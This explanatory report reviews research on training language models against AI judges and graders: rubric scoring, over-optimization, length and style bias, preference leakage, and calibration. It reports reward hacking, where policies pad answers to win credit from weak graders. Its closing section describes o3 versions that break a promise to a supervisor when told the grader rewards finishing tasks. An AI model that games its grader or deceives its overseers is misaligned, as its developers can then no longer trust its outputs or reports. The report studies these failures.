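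The length limit was added because plans grew much longer in early runs. A longer plan is likely to touch on more rubric items, and AI judges tend to favour length anyway. The limit applied to the finished plan but not to the reasoning before it.

### What the experts found

For the final test, 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal, at 45 minutes per assessment, or 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70.0% of the time, plus or minus 5.3 points. Its plans received an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's.

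When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. This lopsided result is about what a 70% preference rate would produce if the experts chose independently. If each expert prefers the trained model's plan with probability 0.7, the model should win unanimously on about 34 goals in 100 (0.7³) and lose unanimously on about 3 (0.3³).

The experts also judged specific qualities. The trained model won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements and 72.5% on soundness, but only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. Its plans were more thorough but also more complicated.

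The grader probably caused the feasibility problem. As training went on, it rated the plans as more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, which was not used in the reward, rated them as less efficient. The experts' judgment of feasibility is consistent with Claude's ratings.

The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, but this figure doesn't measure how many important requirements the rubrics missed.

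### Which parts of the method mattered

Goel and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a smaller, 4-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the share of rubric items that this policy's plans satisfied, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Version | Items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Original model | 12.0% |
| Trained to imitate the summarised solutions | 3.4% |
| Small grader (4B), with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 21.7% |
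| The same, but the grader doesn't see the summarised solution | 20.0% |
| Larger grader (30B), full method | 29.7% |
| Full method plus the drift penalty | 23.3% |
| Full method without the paper's own rubric | 20.9% |
| Full method without the general guidelines | 19.8% |
| Full method without selecting the best goals | 28.8% |

The paper's own rubric and the general guidelines each added about nine or ten points, so the grader needed both a description of what a plan should contain and criteria for judging how well it does so. Selecting the best goals made almost no difference.

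Imitating Llama's summaries made the model much worse, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found that imitating a strong model worked at least as well as training on its labels. The quality of the examples probably explains the difference. Llama's summaries were vague and satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items, and the trained model picked up their style without their content.

These figures depend on Claude's grading, which matched the experts' poorly in some respects. When comparing whole plans, Claude agreed with the majority of the three experts only 50.0% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5 and 73.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude also accepted only about a third of the rubric items that the experts considered satisfied. A consistently strict grader can still rank methods correctly, so large differences in the table are informative, but a difference of one or two points means little.

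The choice of judge matters even more for the other two fields, where no experts took part. Goel and colleagues trained separate models on medical papers and on preprints from eight quantitative subjects. Rubric scores from the three AI judges rose in every field. When the same judges compared whole plans under instructions like the experts', they disagreed about whether training had helped:

| Field | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Experts |
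|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% | 70.0% |
| Preprints in eight subjects | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% | not tested |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% | not tested |

Each figure is the share of comparisons that the trained model won. In machine learning, GPT-5 and Gemini were closer to the experts, which is a reason to trust them more. They may not be closer in medicine, so the evidence that the medical model improved is much weaker.

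### When the grader's score rises but quality falls

A policy that trains against an imperfect grader usually improves at first. Later, the grader's score may keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimization. In the research-plan project, the frozen grader's scores began to diverge from Claude's around step 120. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, so the experts did not assess the effects of further training.

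Two projects from the data company Scale AI continued training for longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. They used GPT-4o-mini as a cheap, weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but did not contribute to the reward.

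Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the rubric items newly credited by the grader were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end, most of the policy's apparent new gains were credited only by the weak grader. With the stronger grader, the share didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

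The graders made three main kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, when it implied something without stating it, or when it mentioned the right topic without making the right point. If a rubric required a warning about bleeding and a safer painkiller, for example, a grader might give full credit for the warning alone. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

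The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong grader, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

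The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. It is far easier to list the facts that belong in an answer about warfarin than all the false or irrelevant things a model might add. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that some safety items have the same flaw. A model can satisfy "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider" with a stock sentence, without identifying any danger. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the rubrics to test this explanation. AI judges also supplied both verdicts, so physicians might have ranked the answers differently.

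### Detecting the peak or delaying the decline

A developer could stop training when a stronger judge's score peaks, but the strongest available model may be the one in training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy first writes answers y with the rubric in view, and the developer then calculates how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

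gap = average of [ℓ(y | question) − ℓ(y | question, rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap's best value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak grader's own score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it gave no indication of when to stop. However, neither the gap nor the panel's rubric scores can be used to detect omissions in the rubric.

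In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to delay the decline. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini's score for Qwen3-8B rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

As a remedy, they ignore a random 30% to 50% of the rubric items at each step, so the policy isn't rewarded for any one item every time. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same items, which keeps the scores comparable. Over the last third of training, leaving out about half the items raised Claude's average from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Peak scores during training rose much less, from 67.5% to 69.8% in science and from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine. The method mostly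 limits the damage from training too long, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would gain less from it.

### A strong model in the expert's place

Another remedy is to correct the grader as the policy changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this with a strong model in place of a human expert. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and planned the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. In both tasks, the grader was based on the same model as the policy.

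Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for experiment plans. They treated these increases as the largest possible gain and measured every other method by the share of it that the method achieved:

share of possible gain = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

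Further training on the expert's own scores made the outputs collapse into repetitive patterns, and the researchers chose by hand when to stop. The best score therefore reflects that choice rather than a natural limit.

With only a prompt, the weak grader achieved 8% of the possible gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for experiment plans (about 7 points) before the expert's rating began to fall. Ye and Benton then tried two ways of passing on the expert's knowledge.

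In the first, the expert model critiqued and scored a small number of outputs, and the researchers turned these critiques and scores into a rubric for the grader. The policy trained until the expert's rating dropped, then the process restarted with new critiques. This achieved up to 35% of the possible gain for stories and about 35% for experiment plans, though for plans it was no better than the plain prompt. Later rubrics added little in either task.

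The second method changed the grader's parameters. The researchers trained the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, then trained the policy against it for several hundred steps. They then collected critiques of the policy's new outputs and updated the grader before continuing.

| How the grader learned | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on critiques | up to 35% | about 35% |
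| Training on 3,000 critiques, then 1,500 more per round | about 80% | 100% |
| Training on a larger set of critiques | 100% | 100% |

The larger set began with 20,000 critiques for stories and 6,000 for experiment plans.

The written critiques were essential. When the story grader learned only from the expert's numerical scores, over-optimization began within 200 steps of every update, even with the larger set. A grader given only the critiques did as well as one given both. Unlike a score of 62, a critique can identify the cliché that made a story mediocre. Preference labels contain even less information than scores, so this result suggests asking experts to explain their choices. But Ye and Benton didn't train a grader on preference pairs.

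Critiques of later outputs also mattered, because an expert who reviews only early outputs never sees the mistakes that training will produce. The researchers restarted the story training from the beginning with graders from different rounds. Graders that had learned from critiques of later outputs produced the full gain, but the first grader, which had learned from critiques of only the original model's stories, did not.

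The same problem limits what a developer can learn from measuring agreement between the grader and the expert in advance. In theory, if the two tend to favour the same answers to a prompt, a small step of training on the grader's scores should raise the expert's rating too. Ye and Benton found that this agreement was useful for choosing between similar graders. But it declined during training, and estimates based on it often predicted an improvement while the expert's rating was falling.

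### What the stand-in leaves untested

Claude Opus supplied both the critiques and the final ratings. A result of 100% therefore means that Opus rated the trained policy as highly as one trained directly on Opus's scores. It wouldn't reveal any flaws that Opus fails to detect.

Opus is also more uniform than a group of human experts. It followed one fixed prompt, which included instructions to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings in stories. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by only 4 or 5 points. Critiques from human experts who disagree with each other might be much harder for a grader to learn from.

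Real critiques would also be expensive. At 45 minutes each, the time Goel and colleagues allowed for an assessment, and $90 an hour for the expert, the first 3,000 would cost about $200,000 and every further 1,500 about $100,000. That is far less than 100,000 expert scores would cost, but still a lot for one task. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

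### Health coaching with new pairs in every round

A judge's scores determined the preference pairs used to train the health-coaching chatbot. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* describes a coach and a simulated client, both based on Qwen2.5-32B. At chosen points in a conversation, the coach wrote three replies and the client wrote three responses to each. This process repeated until the conversation had 81 branches.

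GPT-5.4-mini scored every reply by the coach from 1 to 5 on three skills: encouraging the client to talk about change, responding well to resistance, and empathy. A good question may pay off only later, so each reply also got credit for what followed:

value of a reply = its own score + γ × average value of what follows

The discount γ makes later turns count for less. With γ = 0.9, a question that scores 3 and leads to turns worth 4.5 has a value of 7.05, while advice that also scores 3 but leads to turns worth 2 has a value of 4.8. A pair went into the training data only if one reply was at least as good on all three skills and better on at least one. This rule removes the need to weigh empathy against the other skills, but it discards every pair that involves a trade-off.

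The client trained on the reverse preferences, so it learned to say things that the coach handled badly. This kept the coach's replies different enough in quality to produce useful pairs. After 12 rounds, the coach averaged 4.25 against a difficult client, compared with 3.10 for a coach trained with a client that never changed.

The coach averaged 4.24 across four kinds of simulated client, while GPT-5.5 averaged 3.99 even with the scoring rules in its prompt. Nearly all of that lead came from one client, which the coach's own training had produced. The coach scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 with two of the other three clients and slightly lower with the third. Coaching mistakes, such as unsolicited advice, appeared in 12.5% of GPT-5.5's sentences and 0.3% of the coach's. But the judge that gave the scores and counted the mistakes had also labelled the training pairs.

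The only human check was the practitioner's review of the labels, described earlier. The 62 agreements in 80 pairs were spread over four points in training:

| Training round | Pairs on which the practitioner agreed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18 of 20 |
| 6 | 16 of 20 |
| 9 | 13 of 20 |
| 12 | 15 of 20 |

The researchers suggest that agreement fell because the coach improved. Early pairs often contained one reply with an obvious mistake, while later ones differed only in timing or phrasing. But over-optimization would also lower agreement, because the coach would learn to write replies that the judge overrated. The practitioner didn't compare the early coach with the late one, so the researchers can't tell these explanations apart. With only 20 pairs per round, even the drop from 18 to 13 could be chance.

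A wider score gap didn't make a label more reliable. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 31 of the 40 pairs with the widest gaps, the same rate as across all 80 pairs. This suggests that raising the minimum gap wouldn't remove the remaining errors. The researchers call for a full evaluation by experts as the next step.

### Persian medical reasoning with exam answers

*Gaokerena* (Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues, 2026) drew on about 18,000 medical exam questions that a language model had translated from English into Persian. The questions were multiple-choice, so no judge was needed to decide which answers were right. The model being trained, Aya-Expanse-8B, answered each question with step-by-step reasoning, and its wrong answers became the rejected responses in the preference pairs.

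The chosen response in each preference pair came from one of two methods. In the first, a DeepSeek reasoning model received the correct option and wrote an explanation that led to it. In the second, DeepSeek pointed out the policy's conceptual mistake without giving the correct option, and the policy tried again. If the new answer was correct, it became the chosen response. The first method produced about 19 pairs for every one from the second, and the final set had roughly 11,000 pairs.

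The answer key is the most reliable kind of privileged information, because the people who wrote the exam decided which answers were correct. But it covers only the final option, so DeepSeek could have justified a correct option with a false claim about a drug, and DPO would have taught the policy that claim too. The policy's answer also lost to another model's text in about 95% of pairs, a pattern that harmed training in the *AIR* experiments.

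When both models answered directly, without reasoning first, the trained model, Gaokerena-R, scored 46.28% on a Persian translation of the medical questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The original model scored slightly higher, at 46.64%. Gaokerena-R scored 52.98% when it reasoned through each question five times and gave the answer that won at least three votes. If no answer did, the original model settled the question. The 52.98% is not an even comparison with the original model's score, which came from a single direct answer to each question.

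Some of the improvement may still come from training. Ghassabi and colleagues also sampled five answers from each model to estimate how often at least one of up to three attempts would be right, and Gaokerena-R scored higher. But much of the 6-point gain could come from reasoning and voting, which can help an untrained model too. They also raised the time per question from about 10 seconds to more than three minutes.

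In a separate part of the project, Gaokerena-R answered 1,600 open-ended medical questions, and another DeepSeek model checked the individual claims in its answers. Of the claims the checker could decide, it rated 18% false, or about six per answer. The researchers consider Gaokerena-R unfit for clinical use.

### Experts, stand-ins and answer keys

The four projects used different tests of success, so their results aren't directly comparable.

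| Project | Training signal | Who or what checked the trained model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Scores | 25 machine-learning experts | Preferred in 70% of assessments |
| Ye and Benton | Scores | The model that had supplied the critiques | 80% to 100% of the possible gain |
| Health coaching | Pairs | The judge that had labelled the pairs | 4.24 out of 5, against 3.99 for GPT-5.5 |
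| Ghassabi and colleagues | Pairs | Exam answer keys | 53.0% against 46.6%, with more attempts |

The expert study of research plans is the strongest evidence that a model can improve at specialist work without expert labels. Of the four projects, only this one had people with relevant knowledge assess the trained model's output. But the study covers a single field and compares the trained model with the untrained one. None of the projects trained a second model on expert labels, so they can't show how much quality a developer loses by doing without them.

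The same study gives a rough idea of how misleading an AI model's judgments can be when it replaces an expert. In machine learning, a developer who relied on Claude Sonnet 4 alone would have concluded that training had barely helped, while one who relied on Gemini would have overestimated the improvement. Answer keys avoid this problem, but developers can't use them to assess an explanation, a coaching session or a plan.

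Experts can check trained models in clinical fields too. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), licensed clinicians preferred a trained model's replies to those of the model it started from on every quality they rated. An AI judge agreed with the clinicians' overall preferences at least as closely as the clinicians agreed with one another.

Such a check can also be a better use of an expert's time than labelling. Experts spent 225 hours on research plans and produced 300 comparisons, far too few to cover the 6,872 machine-learning goals in the training set. But they were enough to measure the improvement at the end of the project to within about five points, and to show that the plans had become less feasible.

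## How a judge's systematic errors pass into the trained model

The research plans described earlier probably became less feasible because the judge kept making the same mistake. Random mistakes do far less damage, even when a judge makes just as many of them.

### Random errors and errors with a direction

Suppose a labeller would normally choose answer A with probability p, but reports the opposite choice by accident with probability ε. The chance that the label favours A is then

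P(label A) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, this probability stays on the same side of ½ as p. For example, if A's true score is 2 higher than B's, p is 0.88. With ε = 0.2, A gets 73% of the labels, which corresponds to a gap of about 1, half the true gap. A is still ahead, and more labels make that conclusion more certain.

A developer who knows ε can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected DPO loss for one pair:

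corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(given label) − ε · loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = ½ the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information.

Suppose B is better by 0.5, but A is longer and the judge adds 1.0 for length. The judge then acts as if A were better by 0.5 and picks it with probability σ(0.5), or 0.62. A's share of the labels will usually be between 53% and 72% after 100 labels, and between 61% and 63% after 10,000. Collecting more labels therefore makes the reward model more likely to score A above B, even though B is better.

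Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that preference labels alone can't show whether length really makes an answer better or every labeller overrates length by the same amount, because both explanations fit the labels equally well. A developer needs outside information to decide between them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that human raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and that collecting more of their labels doesn't reliably remove it.

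Ferrara and colleagues tested how a bias shared by annotators affects the trained model by adding signatures, unrelated to quality, to the answers in UltraFeedback. They simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured names associated with women and names associated with Black people by about 1.0 each, the same size as the length bonus above. DPO raised a small Qwen model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, and with a name associated with Black people from 52% to 99%.

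### How much random error training can tolerate

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested random errors by reversing labels. In four test settings, policies trained with ordinary DPO beat their starting model in 72% to 85% of comparisons. With 40% of the labels reversed, they won 55% to 70%. Dr. DPO, a variant designed to resist noise, won 68% to 83% at the same error rate.

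Reward models also get worse gradually as the share of random labels in their training data grows. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench when a quarter of its training labels were random, and 72.2% when three quarters were. Its score fell close to chance, at 53.2%, only when all the labels were random.

Real labeling errors are less evenly spread than random ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) counts 5,957 noisy labels among 97,816 UltraFeedback pairs, or about 6%, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that reversing the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs left most of a reward model's signal intact, while reversing them on the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the model disagreed with one trained on the original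 labels on 40% of pairs, close to the 44% produced by reversing half of all labels at random.

Wu's test is harsher than normal labelling because it reversed the labels on all the closest pairs. But AI judges are less consistent on close pairs, so even a modest average error rate could be harmful.

The usual accuracy test may not reveal the problem. When Wu reversed 10% of labels at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion. Random errors also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed. A reward model may apparently favour longer answers even when it can learn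 nothing from its labels.

### Length bias and length control

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, traced length bias from a labelling model to the policies trained on its labels. In one of their examples, someone asks why leaves change colour in autumn and gets two answers. One is long, with bold text and several paragraphs, but invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored it slightly higher than the other answer, which is short and correct. On RewardBench, FsfairX picked the better answer 95% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 78% when it was shorter.

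Shinoda and colleagues had FsfairX and two other reward models pick the best and worst of five answers to about 60,000 prompts. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the pairs with DPO. Llama's answers became 11% to 20% longer, and Gemma's 18% to 28% longer. Some of the extra text may have been useful, so the increase may not be entirely an error.

The researchers also tried correcting the labels before training. A length penalty subtracts 0.001 from an answer's score for every character. Their own method, CIRM, finds neurons in the reward model whose activity varies with length, bold text and three other surface features, and replaces that activity with a typical value. The table gives the results for Llama with labels from FsfairX. GPT-4 Turbo judged the trained models' answers against its own.

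| Labels used for training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 26.1% | 1,968 |
| FsfairX | 49.7% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 51.2% | 39.5% | 2,345 |

The length penalty reversed the lengthening and improved the adjusted win rate, but lowered the ordinary one. With a smaller reward model, the same penalty overcorrected, making Llama's answers a fifth shorter than before training. CIRM improved both win rates but removed almost none of the extra length.

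Ferrara and colleagues correct the training loss instead. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), adds a number θ for the labeller's bias:

loss = −log σ(u + θΔ)

Here u is the usual DPO score difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Δ is 1 if only the chosen answer is long, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, θ = 1.0 would account for the judge's length bonus, and the policy would learn that B is ahead by 0.5. Since the labels can't determine the true θ, the developer has to choose how much of the preference for length to treat as bias. By default, training starts with θ at zero and adjusts it along with the policy, which tends to keep the policy's answers near their original length.

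The researchers tested this on MultiPref, in which 227 people compared answers. These labels come from people, but DPO would treat an AI judge's length bias the same way. R-DPO and SamPO are earlier variants of DPO with built-in length control.

| Training | Qwen 0.5B, tokens | Qwen, reliance on length | Llama 8B, tokens | Llama, reliance on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | – | 310 | – |
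| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

"Reliance on length" is how much better the policy's implied scores predict people's choices when the answers differ in length than when they don't. R-DPO removed most of the added tokens, but its negative values for reliance on length suggest that the policy had begun to favour shorter answers. BA-DPO removed about half of the added tokens and most of the reliance on length. The right length is unknown, so the added tokens that remain could be padding or useful detail.

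### Style bias is clearer in judges than in trained models

*Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it only slightly. The same judges had almost no position bias, unlike the small models in the passage-ranking study described earlier.

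This experiment didn't train a policy. In MultiPref, people favoured formatted answers about as strongly as longer ones, but DPO affected the two features very differently. After adjusting for length, the share of the small Qwen model's answers with Markdown rose from 58% to 62%, with a margin of error of five points, and Llama's rose from 56% to 57%. Both policies' implied scores were higher for formatted answers, so they had learned the preference even though it barely changed what they wrote. Bias in a judge's labels therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a trained model's writing will change.

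BA-DPO brought the reliance on formatting close to zero for Qwen and halved it for Llama, but it corrects only the features that the developer names. When Ferrara and colleagues named just one of the two kinds of signature, the correction removed only part of that bias and left the other in the policy. Correcting for length can also increase formatting. At its published strength, R-DPO cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with Markdown to 70%.

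### Judges and their own model families

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from three families compared comments on short stories. A large Gemma model favoured comments by smaller Gemma models 3.8 percentage points more often than the other judges did. Llama favoured its own family 2.6 points more often, and Qwen 2.8 points less often.

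A judge may prefer answers from its own model family because they really are better, so it is important to compare its judgments with those of other judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can fail to separate quality from bias. But the other judges can be biased too, so their average isn't a perfect reference.

The bias can pass to a new judge through training. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes small judges that learned from a larger model's labels and written feedback and then overrated that model's answers. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the feedback, the researchers kept only examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had chosen the same answer. The bias shrank but didn't disappear, so some of it must have come from the feedback. This matters for developers who train graders on a stronger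 model's critiques, as Ye and Benton did.

Combining judges from several families can reduce this bias. With three equally weighted judges, a 3.8-point bias in one adds only about 1.3 points to the average. The remedies Song lists include pooling judges and using judges from unrelated families. But the judges that strongly preferred Markdown came from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so a panel of those judges would still favour formatted answers.

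### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the students. Gemini and GPT-4o each tended to favour their own student over the other's.

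To measure this leakage, the researchers compared the win rates two judges gave the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above that, so the leakage for that student is 20%. The final score averages the leakage for the two judges' students.

The table gives scores for Mistral 7B students trained with GPT-4o and Gemini.

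| How the judge was related to the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers that the student imitated | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only supplied preference labels for DPO | 5.2% |

The 5.2% score in the last row is the most relevant here. If both judges favour their own students equally, it means that each student wins about 53% of comparisons under the judge that labelled its training data and 47% under the other. The effect is small, and it comes from only one student architecture and one pair of judges. The score also varied by benchmark, from 7.7% on one to 2.7% on the other.

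Preference labelling probably causes less leakage than imitation because the labeller chooses between existing answers, while imitation copies the labeller's writing directly. A pipeline in which the judge also writes the revisions could fall in between. Leakage also doesn't always occur, as the scores for imitation between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were close to zero.

Style seems to account for much of the effect. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Changing only the wording lowered it to 11.2%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, so asking a judge whether its student wrote an answer is a poor check. A small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82% of the time.

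Li and colleagues also tested remedies on comparisons that people had labelled, measuring how much more often GPT-4 erred in favour of its students than against them. The difference was 17.8 percentage points at first and 18.3 with a new prompt. Calibration, which uses a separate set of examples to estimate and adjust for the judge's bias, reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

That still leaves a sizeable bias, so a developer should also use an unrelated model for the final test, as Xia and colleagues did.

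### Preferences that run in circles

A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can match all three preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. If each answer wins equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal. The cycle therefore acts more like noise than a consistent bias, but it can make the choice of best and worst answers arbitrary.

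In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Max compare several models' answers to the same questions. It judged each pair in both orders, and they counted the pair as a tie if its preference reversed. About 68% of the answers belonged to a group that contained a loop of preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The 68% figure may overstate the problem, because it is not the share of individual choices that were wrong. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except for declaring a tie between the first and last, all seven count as part of a loop, because the chain of wins and the tie connect each answer to the others.

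ELSPR ranks the answers in each loop by how many comparisons they won and discards the labels that disagree with that ranking, about 20% of the data. Yu and colleagues trained small Qwen judges on the original and cleaned labels, then tested them on answers from other models. The share of answers in loops fell from 64.3% with the original labels to 50.5% with the cleaned ones. Removing 20% of the labels at random gave results similar to using them all, so the improvement didn't come just from having less data.

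The cleaned judges were more consistent, but their agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have no loops, so this filter can't detect a pure length bias. Yu and colleagues didn't train a policy, so it is unknown whether removing the loops would improve a policy's answers.

### Calibrating the judge with CaLLM

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes CaLLM, a method that adjusts a judge's probabilities to match human choices. Suppose that when the first answer is much longer, the judge gives it an 80% chance of being better, but people choose it only 65% of the time. CaLLM would lower the probability to about 65% for similar pairs. The method searches a numerical summary of the two answers for groups where the judge is consistently too confident or not confident enough, so developers don't have to name the biases in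 advance.

In tests on five sets of human-labelled pairs, CaLLM cut the judge's error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best alternatives cut it by 36%, 22% and 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Giving CaLLM data on which answer was longer, which came first and which came from the judge's family reduced the remaining length error by about a third.

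The results depend on having enough human labels. On the largest set, with about 74,000 pairs, the remaining length error was 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for the next best method. On the smallest, with 709 pairs, a position error of 13.4% and a family error of 11.9% remained. Each test used four fifths of the pairs for calibration, or roughly 570 to 59,000 labels. At the earlier estimate of $15 per expert label, those labels would cost about $8,500 to $890,000.

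CaLLM also treats the human choices as correct, so if the annotators favour long answers, as MultiPref's did, it will preserve that preference. A developer could use the corrected probabilities as soft labels, but the researchers have so far tested only the judge, not whether these labels produce a better policy.

### What people can catch

An audit can be much cheaper than relabelling a dataset if the developer knows what to look for. In the worked example, an expert without the length bias would choose A only 38% of the time. By the earlier rule for sample sizes, about 175 expert judgments on similar pairs would usually be enough to detect this preference for B, at a cost of about $2,600 if each judgment costs $15. The developer would then know that the judge is wrong about these pairs and could correct for length or change the judge.

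People can also find problems that nobody thought to test for. Wu recalls that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

But people often miss a wrong label if they see it before making their own choice. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed the swap 91% of the time. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then defended the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

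Experts might do better on questions in their own field, and they might check an AI's choice more carefully than one they believe is their own. Even so, it is safer for them to label the pairs before seeing the judge's choice, as the health-coaching practitioner did.

### When the model learns what the grader wants

A policy could also learn to infer what its grader rewards and produce that. This would be harder to correct than a fixed preference for length, because the policy's behaviour could change whenever its inferences about the grader changed.

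*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

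The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, even though they needed it to finish a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also chose what the grader rewarded more often across 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, although the trend was weaker on some tests. Their behavior changed little in tests where users, company leaders and the law conflicted.

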